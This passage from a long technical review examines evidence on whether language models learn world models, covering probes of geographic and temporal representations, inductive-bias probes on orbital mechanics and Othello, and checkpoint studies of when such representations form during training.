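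R² rises with model size in every row. Gurnee and Tegmark single out New York, where the largest model has its biggest relative advantage, and suggest that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. R² for New York grew by almost two-thirds, but from a very low starting value. The largest model still leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and by the measure in the last column, New York improved less than any other list.

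All three Llama-2 models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences between them. The Pythia models did much worse, possibly because they were trained on only 300 billion tokens, as Gurnee and Tegmark suspect. Comparisons between model families therefore mix the effects of size and data.

Probes can also recover city coordinates from newer models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.43 to 0.68 for cities in all 17 models tested, which came from five families and had 0.6 to 72 billion weights. R² varied by no more than 0.25 across this 120-fold range of sizes. The probes scored near zero when the researchers shuffled the coordinates, so they were not just fitting noise, but this control doesn't show how much information about location the names themselves contain.

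### What the names give away

The spelling of a place's name can hint at its location. A name ending in "-ovo", for example, probably belongs to a place in Eastern Europe. Garg therefore used spelling as a baseline for the Llama-2 results, similar to the Othello baseline that ignored flips. Spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for places in the world and the United States. The probes achieved 63% to 77% of the possible improvement over this baseline, so most of what spelling left unexplained did reflect information beyond the names.

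For historical figures, the share recovered rose from 46% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 58% in the 70-billion one. For headlines, it rose from 21% to 54%. The larger model's raw score for headlines is about a third higher (0.746 versus 0.564), but its score above the baseline is more than twice as high. Accounting for a baseline can therefore make the effect of size look larger as well as smaller.

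*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word embeddings as another baseline. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that usually appear near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz represented "Columbia University" by averaging the vectors for "Columbia" and "University". Word order doesn't affect the average, and no network processes the name.

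Such vectors contain geographic information because texts about the same region share vocabulary. For example, the names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "organising", while the names of places further west were more similar to those of American universities. On the lists that Gurnee and Tegmark released, probes on averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the locations of places worldwide and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year a historical figure died.

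Averaging cannot tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles, which are just as fixed but refer to one particular place or person. These are the results for the names that have such a vector:

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death |
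|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged words (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and nearly match Llama-2's on dates. The comparison favors them because a transformer has to infer which Paris a name refers to, while each article vector already belongs to one specific place. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the names. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough for a high R², not as a fair comparison with transformers.

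The match with Pythia is also less close than R² suggests, since Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² uses squared errors, which give large errors more weight, so a few very bad predictions can offset many good ones. A model that usually places names well but sometimes mistakes one place for another would produce this pattern.

Longer activation vectors probably explain little of the larger models' advantage. A probe with more inputs can score higher without a better representation, and each vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. But when Barenholtz reduced the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model to 300 numbers, R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude.

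### A high score from the country alone

A probe can score close to 1 with very little geography. R² is

1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true longitude of a place, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average longitude of all places. Suppose one country has towns at longitudes 0 and 4, and another has towns at 100 and 104. The average is 52, so the second sum is 52² + 48² + 48² + 52² = 10,016.

A probe that can read only the country predicts 2 for both towns in the first country and 102 for both in the second. Each prediction is 2 degrees off, so the sum of squared errors is 4 × 2² = 16 and R² is 0.998. A probe that swaps the two towns in each country, reversing east and west, is 4 degrees off for each town. Its sum of squared errors is 64, and R² is still 0.994.

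The real data are similar. Barenholtz built a predictor that is given the true country of each place and predicts the average position of that country. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A similar predictor, given the century of each historical figure's death, reached 1.00. All three Llama-2 models score lower than these predictors. So the rise from 0.881 to 0.911 for world places is not evidence that larger models represent positions within a country better, because they may only be sorting more places into the right country.

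Barenholtz measured finer geography directly by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions, then correlating the remainders. These within-country correlations are weak, though higher for Llama-2 than for the other sources. Barenholtz also replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the true country. This raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though it removed all the probe's information about positions within countries. At least some of the gain came from correcting places that the probe had placed in the wrong country.

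The correlations are weak partly because predicting the right country reduces the probe's error far more than predicting the right position within that country. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries then rose to 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2, and to 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia. Both models therefore encode more local geography than the original probe detected. Llama-2 encodes slightly more than Pythia, but it was also trained on far more text.

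### Countries and continents the probe has not seen

If a model stores only country labels, the probe has to supply the map, by learning from its training names where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this problem and tested for it by leaving a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probe's training data. They measured the "proximity error", which is the share of items whose predicted positions lie closer to the true position than the prediction for the right item does. Random predictions give 50%. These are the errors in percent for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models:

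| Names (what they left out) | 7 billion, seen | 7 billion, left out | 70 billion, seen | 70 billion, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places (country) | 7.1 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| US places (state) | 14.4 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| New York places (borough) | 33.1 | 47.3 | 26.2 | 43.3 |
| Historical figures (century) | 12.9 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Songs, films and books (decade) | 14.7 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
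| Headlines (year) | 25.8 | 26.4 | 18.2 | 20.0 |

The larger model is clearly better at placing names in US states that were in the probe's training data, but hardly better in states that were left out. The extra accuracy of larger models on US places seems to come mostly from information that a probe can use only in regions it was trained on. In New York, even the largest model does only slightly better than chance on a left-out borough. On left-out countries, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest error of the three models, at 15.6%.

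With dates, by contrast, leaving out a century barely affects the error at either size, and the larger model keeps its advantage. This test is fairly easy, however, because the centuries just before and after the missing one share much of its vocabulary, and the probe can place people from that century between them.

Barenholtz left out larger blocks, either a whole continent or a fifth of the historical figures, grouped by year of death. On left-out continents, every representation did worse than always guessing the average position, which gives a negative R². The R² values for latitude and longitude were −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.31 and −0.74 for Pythia, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. On left-out periods, Llama-2 and Pythia scored 0.19 and 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

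The activations could still contain a map of the world even though the probe fails on left-out continents. A probe fitted without the Americas has few training examples far west of Africa. It can also lower its training error by using features of individual countries, which don't help on a new continent. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes tended to place left-out countries in the right direction from the other places, but not at the right coordinates. They take this as weak evidence that the model has some geometry of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees.

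Barenholtz's largest transformer was Llama-2-7B, which has a tenth as many weights as the largest model in the original study. Barenholtz acknowledges that much larger models may do more than coarse sorting, or may generalise better to left-out continents. These results weaken the case for a world map in Llama-2-7B, but they cannot show whether that case gets stronger with model size, because the two transformers also differ in their training data.

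### Organisation in Qwen3 models of different sizes

Gurnee and Tegmark expect model size to change how the representation is organised as well. They conjecture that a model locates a place by combining nearby reference points, and that larger models add more points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities. They did not test this in their experiments.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, compared how models of different sizes organise facts about the text, rather than facts about the world outside it. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The model's activations might hold two counts, the number of sentences since the language last changed and the number since the topic last changed. "Temporal" in the title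 refers to these counts, not to dates. Linear probes could read both counts in all ten models in the main experiment, but read the topic count much less accurately.

To find out whether the models store the two counts separately, Zhang and Marin-Llobet averaged the activations for each combination of counts and fitted

μ(a, b) = m + u(a) + v(b) + ε(a, b)

Here μ(a, b) is the average for language count a and topic count b, m is the overall average, and u and v are the separate contributions of the two counts. The remainder, ε, is small if these contributions simply add together, and large if each combination of counts has its own pattern. The researchers also estimated the directions for each count from two halves of the documents and measured the angle between the two estimates, which is small if the directions are reproducible. The last row shows the results after shuffling the counts.

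| Qwen3 model | Share of variance in ε | Angle, language | Angle, topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 12.1% | 17.2° | 58.7° |
| 1.7 billion | 14.6% | 22.2° | 51.7° |
| 4 billion | 15.9% | 27.0° | 51.7° |
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 19.7° | 53.4° |
| 14 billion | 12.7% | 20.2° | 41.1° |
| Shuffled counts | about 50% | 84–86° | 84–86° |

The counts are mostly additive at every size, and neither ε nor the language angle rises or falls steadily with size (rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.20). Five models are too few to detect anything but a very strong trend, and the topic directions do look most reproducible in the largest model. Still, the organisation stays much the same across a 23-fold increase in size. This is weak evidence about geography, because even the smallest model has room to represent two counts with three values each. The locations of tens of thousands of places could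 depend much more on size.

### Answering questions about places

Truong and colleagues tested whether models can answer questions about places, without looking at their activations. Their benchmark, which Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) introduced in *GPSBench*, has 17 tasks. Nine need only calculation, such as the distance between two pairs of coordinates, and eight need geographic knowledge, such as which city lies at a given latitude and longitude. They gave the tasks to 14 models without tools. Four of these were Qwen3 models of known size, with these scores in percent:

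| Test | 8 billion | 14 billion | 30 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation tasks, average | 33.3 | 35.4 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| Geography tasks, average | 47.1 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 69.8 |
| Country at given coordinates | 59.4 | 63.4 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| Province or state | 26.4 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 52.5 |
| City | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Both averages rise with model size. Truong and colleagues mention a slight dip between 8 and 14 billion weights, but it does not appear in their detailed scores.

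The average score on the geography tasks is a poor measure of how much geography a model has learned. Most of the rise between the smallest and the largest model comes from two tasks. Scores rise from 3.8% to 92.6% for picking the outlier among five cities, and from 12.4% to 70.9% for picking the nearest of four. Random guessing would score 20% and 25%, so missing knowledge cannot be the smallest model's only problem. It may have failed to give its answers in the required form. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's training examples, its score on the outlier task rose from 8.1% to 64.6%, while its scores on most of the other geography tasks fell. Practice with the task explains this better than new knowledge of where cities are.

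The questions about countries and provinces give better evidence that larger models hold more facts. The score for countries rises by 27 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, and the score for provinces doubles. The score for cities stays close to zero, partly because the test is strict. Given the coordinates of Villanueva, Colombia, for example, GPT-4.1 named Maicao, another town in the same province, and got no credit. The task is also the reverse of probing, so a model may represent roughly where Villanueva is when it reads the name but fail to produce the name from its coordinates.

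The Qwen3 models differ in more than size. The two largest use only some of their weights for each token, 3 billion in the 30-billion model and 22 billion in the 235-billion one. The 30-billion model uses fewer weights at a time than the 8-billion model, but it names the right country more often. This may be because the number of facts a model stores depends more on its total weights than on how many it uses at once. But the two largest models are also later versions and may have been trained better.

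Other models did better on cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed, scored highest, at 23.0%. The models' average score was 14.7% for North America and 2.6% for South Asia. Truong and colleagues attribute this gap to how unevenly the training text covers the world.

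## Can a model predict well and still have learned the wrong world?

Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens predicted what observers on Earth would see, but it wrongly implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that accurate predictions can come from a wrong picture of the world. Illegal moves exposed the weaknesses of the chess networks, but a network that hardly ever makes a mistake needs a different kind of test.

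In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the network on new data and study how it generalises. They call this test an inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate one way rather than another when the data allow both. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one changes the network.

### The probe on a line with five positions

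The simplest world in the experiments is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The frog starts on pad 1 and cannot jump off either end. A network learns to predict the next call from the calls so far. The world state is the pad the frog is on, so "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" lead to the same state, pad 2.

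The experimenter now gives each pad a random label, say 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 sequences with the label of the final pad. The fine-tuned network then labels new sequences. If it extrapolates by pad, it will give the two sequences above the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time, and compute

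R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The first score measures whether the network respects the state, and the second whether it distinguishes states. A network that always answers 0 does perfectly on the first and fails the second. The scores resemble the compression and distinction metrics, but they concern what a network learns next. Two different pads get the same random label half the time, so even an ideal learner separates them in only half the trials. The published scores allow for this, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model:

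| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (recurrent), trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent), trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

"Untrained" networks start the fine-tuning from random weights. The trained networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, yet many of these networks' scores are far from 1. On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues added more. The transformer did worse than the recurrent networks.

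The Othello scores are harder to interpret because the untrained transformer did at least as well as the trained one. The test uses 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, so knowing which moves were played, without their order, is not enough to distinguish the final boards. But the test also includes the shorter sequences at the start of each ordering, where this information helps a lot. This may explain the untrained network's scores.

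Training on moves taught the transformer something reusable about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to say whether there were more black or white discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. They also report that networks with better probe scores did better on three tasks of this kind, but they give the correlations without a sign. Recalculating the correlations between accuracy and their summary ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Higher probe scores therefore went with lower accuracy on the new tasks, partly because one untrained network had an extreme ratio.

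### Boards with the same legal moves

A network that doesn't extrapolate by the full state may group states by their legal next moves. On the line, pads 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three calls. In Othello, the openings C5 and D6 give White the same three replies. Vafa and colleagues computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. All five network designs showed this pattern in both worlds.

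When networks were fine-tuned to output the whole board, even the boards they got wrong often had the same set of legal moves as the true board.

One reply is that the training task requires only this coarser state. In random play, two boards with the same legal moves have the same next-move probabilities, so distinguishing them does not improve the network's prediction at that moment. The difference matters later, because another "left" is illegal after a jump left from pad 2 to pad 1 but legal after the same jump from pad 3. However, a transformer can use all the earlier calls when it predicts that later move, so it does not need to have stored the pad.

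Teoh and colleagues make this argument in terms of a "belief state", a summary bₜ of the sequence so far that predicts the future as well as the full sequence does:

P(future | bₜ) = P(future | x₁, …, xₜ)

Next-token training does not guarantee that a transformer's final activations form such a summary. Teoh and colleagues therefore add a second objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that if training meets both objectives perfectly, the activations must be a belief state.

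Ordinary training can retain information about parts of the board that don't affect the next move. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a transformer on random Othello games and divided each board's squares into those that affect the legal next moves and those that do not. Linear probes decoded the states of the second group less accurately, and the gap widened in deeper layers, but their accuracy was still better than chance.

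To find out why, Rofin and colleagues retrained the network on the same games in the same order and split every update into three parts. The direct part comes from errors on the next move. The "pre-cached" part comes from errors on later moves, which affect the current activations because later positions attend to them. The shared part comes from using the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful elsewhere also runs here. For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct part had no clear effect (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), but the pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) both helped the representation form. Next-move training therefore favours the coarser state but still pushes the network somewhat towards learning the whole board.

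### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals. To turn each coordinate into a token, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position by training on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

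The transformer's predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between records, so guessing that a planet has not moved already gives an R² of about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this guess's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the next position, and the force between two bodies at distance r is

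F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe the strengths of its predicted forces on a larger sample of simulated systems. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). It found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true state.

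The nearest-neighbour method had an advantage because it was given the masses. A small planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no network can infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

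A more basic objection is that fine-tuning may destroy the representation under study. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared the network's activations before and after fine-tuning. Their similarity, measured by CKA, fell sharply in the deep layers. The fine-tuned network no longer represented changing quantities, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. When they kept the network's weights fixed, a linear probe recovered the inverse-square relation on unfamiliar systems.

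This is good evidence that a network can fail after fine-tuning even if it had the information before. But the linear probe doesn't show whether the network uses this information when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues wanted to know. In Othello, at least, the amount of fine-tuning made little difference. The transformer's R-IB and D-IB were 0.78 and 0.59 after 10 updates, and 0.71 and 0.63 after 500.

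### Bins or continuous coordinates

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the experiment's design, starting with the bins. Each bin's vector starts out random, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an R² of only 0.86. The order of the bins was roughly right over long distances but scrambled over short ones.

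Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out gravity. This seems too strong, because a network that predicts orbits so accurately must handle neighbouring bins correctly somewhere. They acknowledge that it may do so in a nonlinear form.

To see what improves the map, they trained small transformers on points that move back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained variance followed

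1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

Ten times as much data divides this by about 14, and offsetting a doubling of the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. Longer vectors helped only up to about eight numbers. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data shrank as D grew towards 100 million tokens, and vectors of 768 numbers did no better than vectors of 32. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more, although bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

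A network can avoid bins by reading and predicting the coordinates as continuous numbers, which turns classification into regression. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues trace this to accumulated errors. To predict many steps ahead, the network must use its own predictions as input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by rounding every prediction. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, regression beat classification at every data size they tested.

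### Two positions or a hundred

Even then, the network did not learn a precise representation of force until Liu and colleagues shortened its context, the number of past positions it can see. The reason follows from Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t)

a(t) = −GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends the path towards the sun, and a(t) is the gravitational force per unit of the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions can get the straight-line part by subtraction, but it has to compute the pull of gravity to get the rest right. With 100 positions, it can work out the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse from the past points and continue the curve without computing a force.

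Results from linear probes are consistent with this account. In networks with a context of two, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of 100, they recovered the force with about 0.9 and the ellipse with 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the short-context solution Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. Between these lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew.

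The Keplerian networks also predicted orbits more accurately. If two positions each contain a small independent error, the typical error in 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points instead averages the errors out. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours ellipses when the network can see enough of the past.

A context of two positions is enough only because the sun's mass is the same in every orbit in Liu and colleagues' simulations. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies, and a network needs at least three positions to infer the acceleration and from it the mass. Liu and colleagues also used only linear probes, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian network would use force to extrapolate after fine-tuning on a new task.

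### When more data would help

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the paper, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique". An ellipse exactly describes the orbit of one planet around one star, so the Keplerian solution makes no errors on such orbits. Training on more of them therefore cannot correct it, and enlarging the network gives no added reason to expect a solution based on forces. More data can help when the network's current solution makes mistakes on that data, as with the poorly ordered bins. More parameters can help when the network is too small for the better solution, but the bin vectors were already large enough at about eight numbers.

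The lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says the key is "not providing more data or larger models" but a few simple assumptions about the physical world. The argument above supports this for ellipses and forces, but the experiments do not test it directly. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of data and the length of the vectors to study the map of positions and prediction accuracy, not to see whether a network with a long context would eventually switch from ellipses to forces.

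*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 bins, next-token prediction and a long context, but also trained the network to output each body's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts improved, although it did not use this extra output to make them. Because the experimenters supplied angular momentum as a label, the result does not show that the network would have learned it from prediction alone.

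Liu suggests more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion while Newton's laws still apply. One example is three bodies of similar mass that attract one another. Vafa, Liu, Christou and their colleagues all left out the pull between planets, so their training data had no chaotic motion of this kind, which would favor learning forces over fitting ellipses.

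## When does the representation form in small, controlled training runs?

Nearly all the probes described so far were trained on finished networks, so they cannot show when a representation formed. A checkpoint study addresses this by probing copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, the researcher records the activations on a set of inputs, trains a probe on some of those activations, and tests it on the rest. Plotting the test scores over the course of training shows when the information became readable.

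A probe trained on the finished network may fail on earlier checkpoints, even if they represent the same quantity, because a network can change the directions it uses during training. Training a new probe for each checkpoint takes more work but avoids this problem. Suppose the final probe computes w · x, and the activations at an earlier checkpoint were the same except for a rotation, Rx. The final probe would then compute w · (Rx), which may be meaningless. A new probe with weights Rw would recover the quantity perfectly, because (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x.

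A fixed probe's threshold can also become outdated. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained probes at the end of a number grid's clues to detect which digits were already present in each part of the grid, then applied them unchanged while the network filled in the rest. Accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to the probes' threshold between "present" and "absent", because most digits were absent at first and present later. These probes were applied at later positions in the same sequence, but a probe trained at one checkpoint and applied at another could fail in the same way.

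A new probe at every checkpoint avoids both problems. Its scores are comparable, however, only if its task stays equally hard throughout training.

### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer with 350 million weights to write programs for a simulated robot. The robot stands on an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers. Its five operations are move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples lists five pairs of grids, each a random starting grid and its result, followed by the random program of 6 to 10 operations that turns one into the other. The text never shows the grids in between.

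Every 4,000 updates, or about 5% of the run, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs for training and test examples. They executed each program one operation at a time and trained new probes to predict three features of the intermediate state: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes' input was the average of the activations over all layers, and their combined score was

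(a₁ a₂ a₃)^(1/3)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the accuracies for the three features. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right results. Jin and Rinard divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Share of the run | Programs the model wrote | Correct programs | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Babbling" | 0 to 50% | Often highly repetitive | About 10% | Noisy, sometimes high |
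| "Syntax acquisition" | 50 to 75% | Rapidly more varied | 10% to 25% | Falls to its minimum |
| "Semantics acquisition" | 75 to 100% | About as varied as before | 25% to 92.4% | Rises steadily |

The high early scores are weak evidence about the network. About 20% of the way through the run, the model produced the same program for every task, which picked up a marker nine times. The robot never moves or turns under this program, so a probe that always predicts the starting position is right every time. Once the model began to write varied programs, probing became harder, which alone could have lowered the scores. The minimum in the second phase is therefore not evidence that the network lost information.

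Over the second half of the run, the probe scores rose closely in line with the share of correct programs. R² was 0.904 for a linear probe, 0.886 for a probe with one hidden layer and 0.821 for one with two. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the p-values that Jin and Rinard report imply only nine checkpoints, all from one run. Any two quantities that rise together over nine checkpoints will correlate strongly. The numbers from 1 to 9 and their squares, for example, give an R² of 0.95.

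### Changing what the operations mean

If the activations held only the starting grids and a list of operations, a powerful enough probe could learn to execute the programs itself and work out the robot's position. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but changed the rules for executing the programs, then trained new probes to predict the new states. A probe that was executing the programs itself should learn the new rules about as well as the old ones.

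In the "flip" version, left and right turns swap meanings. The "adversarial" version reassigns all five operations, so that "turn right", for example, now moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. Take a robot that faces north and the program "turn right, move". Under the original rules, it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under the flipped rules, it ends one square to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial rules, it ends one square to the north, facing west. These are the probe scores in percent at the end of training:

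| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original rules always give the highest score. Their lead over the flipped rules is also a better measure of when the representation forms than the raw scores are, because repetitive programs make both sets of rules equally easy. This lead was close to zero during the first phase, when the raw scores were misleadingly high, and grew towards the end of training.

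Neither version is a perfect control. Four of the five operations turn the robot under the adversarial rules, compared with two under the original ones, so the robot's direction may be harder to track. The flipped rules are about as hard as the original ones, but the path they produce is usually a mirror image of the original. A probe could therefore work out the flipped path from a representation of the true state, which would make the lead look too small.

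The prompt could also exaggerate the original probe's lead, because it includes the resulting grids under the original rules, which help only that probe. Jin and Rinard therefore blanked out these grids and fed the model the same reference programs at every checkpoint, which also avoids repetitive output. For the state one operation back, the linear probe's score still rose with the share of correct programs (R² of 0.84). Its lead over the adversarial rules was 9.1 points at the end, but its lead over the flipped rules shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7. The model had never seen blank results in training, so the small lead may reflect the unfamiliar prompt. Still, the evidence that the model tracks the robot is weaker than the original comparison suggests.

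Recall of training examples does not explain the scores. Every training program had at least six operations, so the text never included the result of a shorter one. The largest probe still read the direction with 87% to 89% accuracy after each of the first five operations. Its accuracy for position fell from 93% after one operation to 63% after eight, as one would expect if errors accumulate while the model follows the program.

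### A map that settles early

Park's network, which answers geometry questions about coded cities, formed its world representation much earlier in its run. When Park trained it on angles alone, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) plateaued at first while nearby cities began to cluster in the activations. Then the loss dropped and the clusters formed a map. R² for the coordinates rose shortly before the network's accuracy on angles did. The map's form hardly changed after about 15% of the run, although the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

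The early probe scores are easier to trust here than in the robot study because Park's probes were applied to activations for the same cities at every checkpoint, regardless of how the network would have answered.

The figure of 15% is approximate. Park plotted the main directions of variation in the activations at six checkpoints for three of the tasks, and the plots look much the same from the third checkpoint on. The third checkpoint came at update 49,224 of 328,146, or 15% of the run, and the second at 7.5%, so the form may have settled at any time between them. Small changes after 15% might also not show in the plots. Computing CKA between the activations at 15% and at the end would measure them, but Park does not report it. The order of events on the angle task may not hold for other tasks, since the relationship between loss, performance and R² differed from task to task.

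### Why the share of a run is a poor clock

It is tempting to conclude that the map formed early and the robot representation late. The comparison comes out differently when time is measured in other ways:

| Measure of time | Park: the map's form has settled | Jin and Rinard: the last phase begins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run | 15% | 75% |
| Updates | 49,000 | 57,000 |
| Passes through the training set | 6.3 | About 4.5 |
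| Tokens read | About 0.15 billion (distance task) | About 1.9 billion |

The map forms five times as early as the other event when measured by share of the run, and about 12 times as early when measured by tokens. The two happen at nearly the same number of updates, and the map forms later when measured by passes through the data. They are also different kinds of event, since one is the end of visible change and the other is the start of a steady rise.

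The percentage of a run completed at a given moment depends on how long the run lasts. If Park had stopped after 100,000 updates, the same moment would have come 49% of the way through. A shorter run would also change the training, because both experiments lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on a schedule tied to the planned length. By the start of Jin and Rinard's last phase, the learning rate had fallen to about 30% of its peak.

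The training data probably account for some of the real difference in timing. Park's network has to store the locations of 5,075 cities, each of which appears in about 400 of the million distance lines. The robot model cannot store its answers because every example has new grids, so it has to learn a procedure. It also gets little practice at writing programs, which make up only about one token in a hundred because ten grids of 64 squares precede each one. In a typical distance line, the answer takes up about one character in eight. From about 20% to 50% of the run, the robot model's predictions of the reference programs hardly improved. Neither study varied these features separately, so their effect on timing is a guess.

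The loss may be a better guide to when the representation forms than any of these. In both runs, the representation formed only when a loss plateau ended and the network began to predict the relevant tokens better. Park likewise observes that the time the map settles seems related to the first large drop in loss.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

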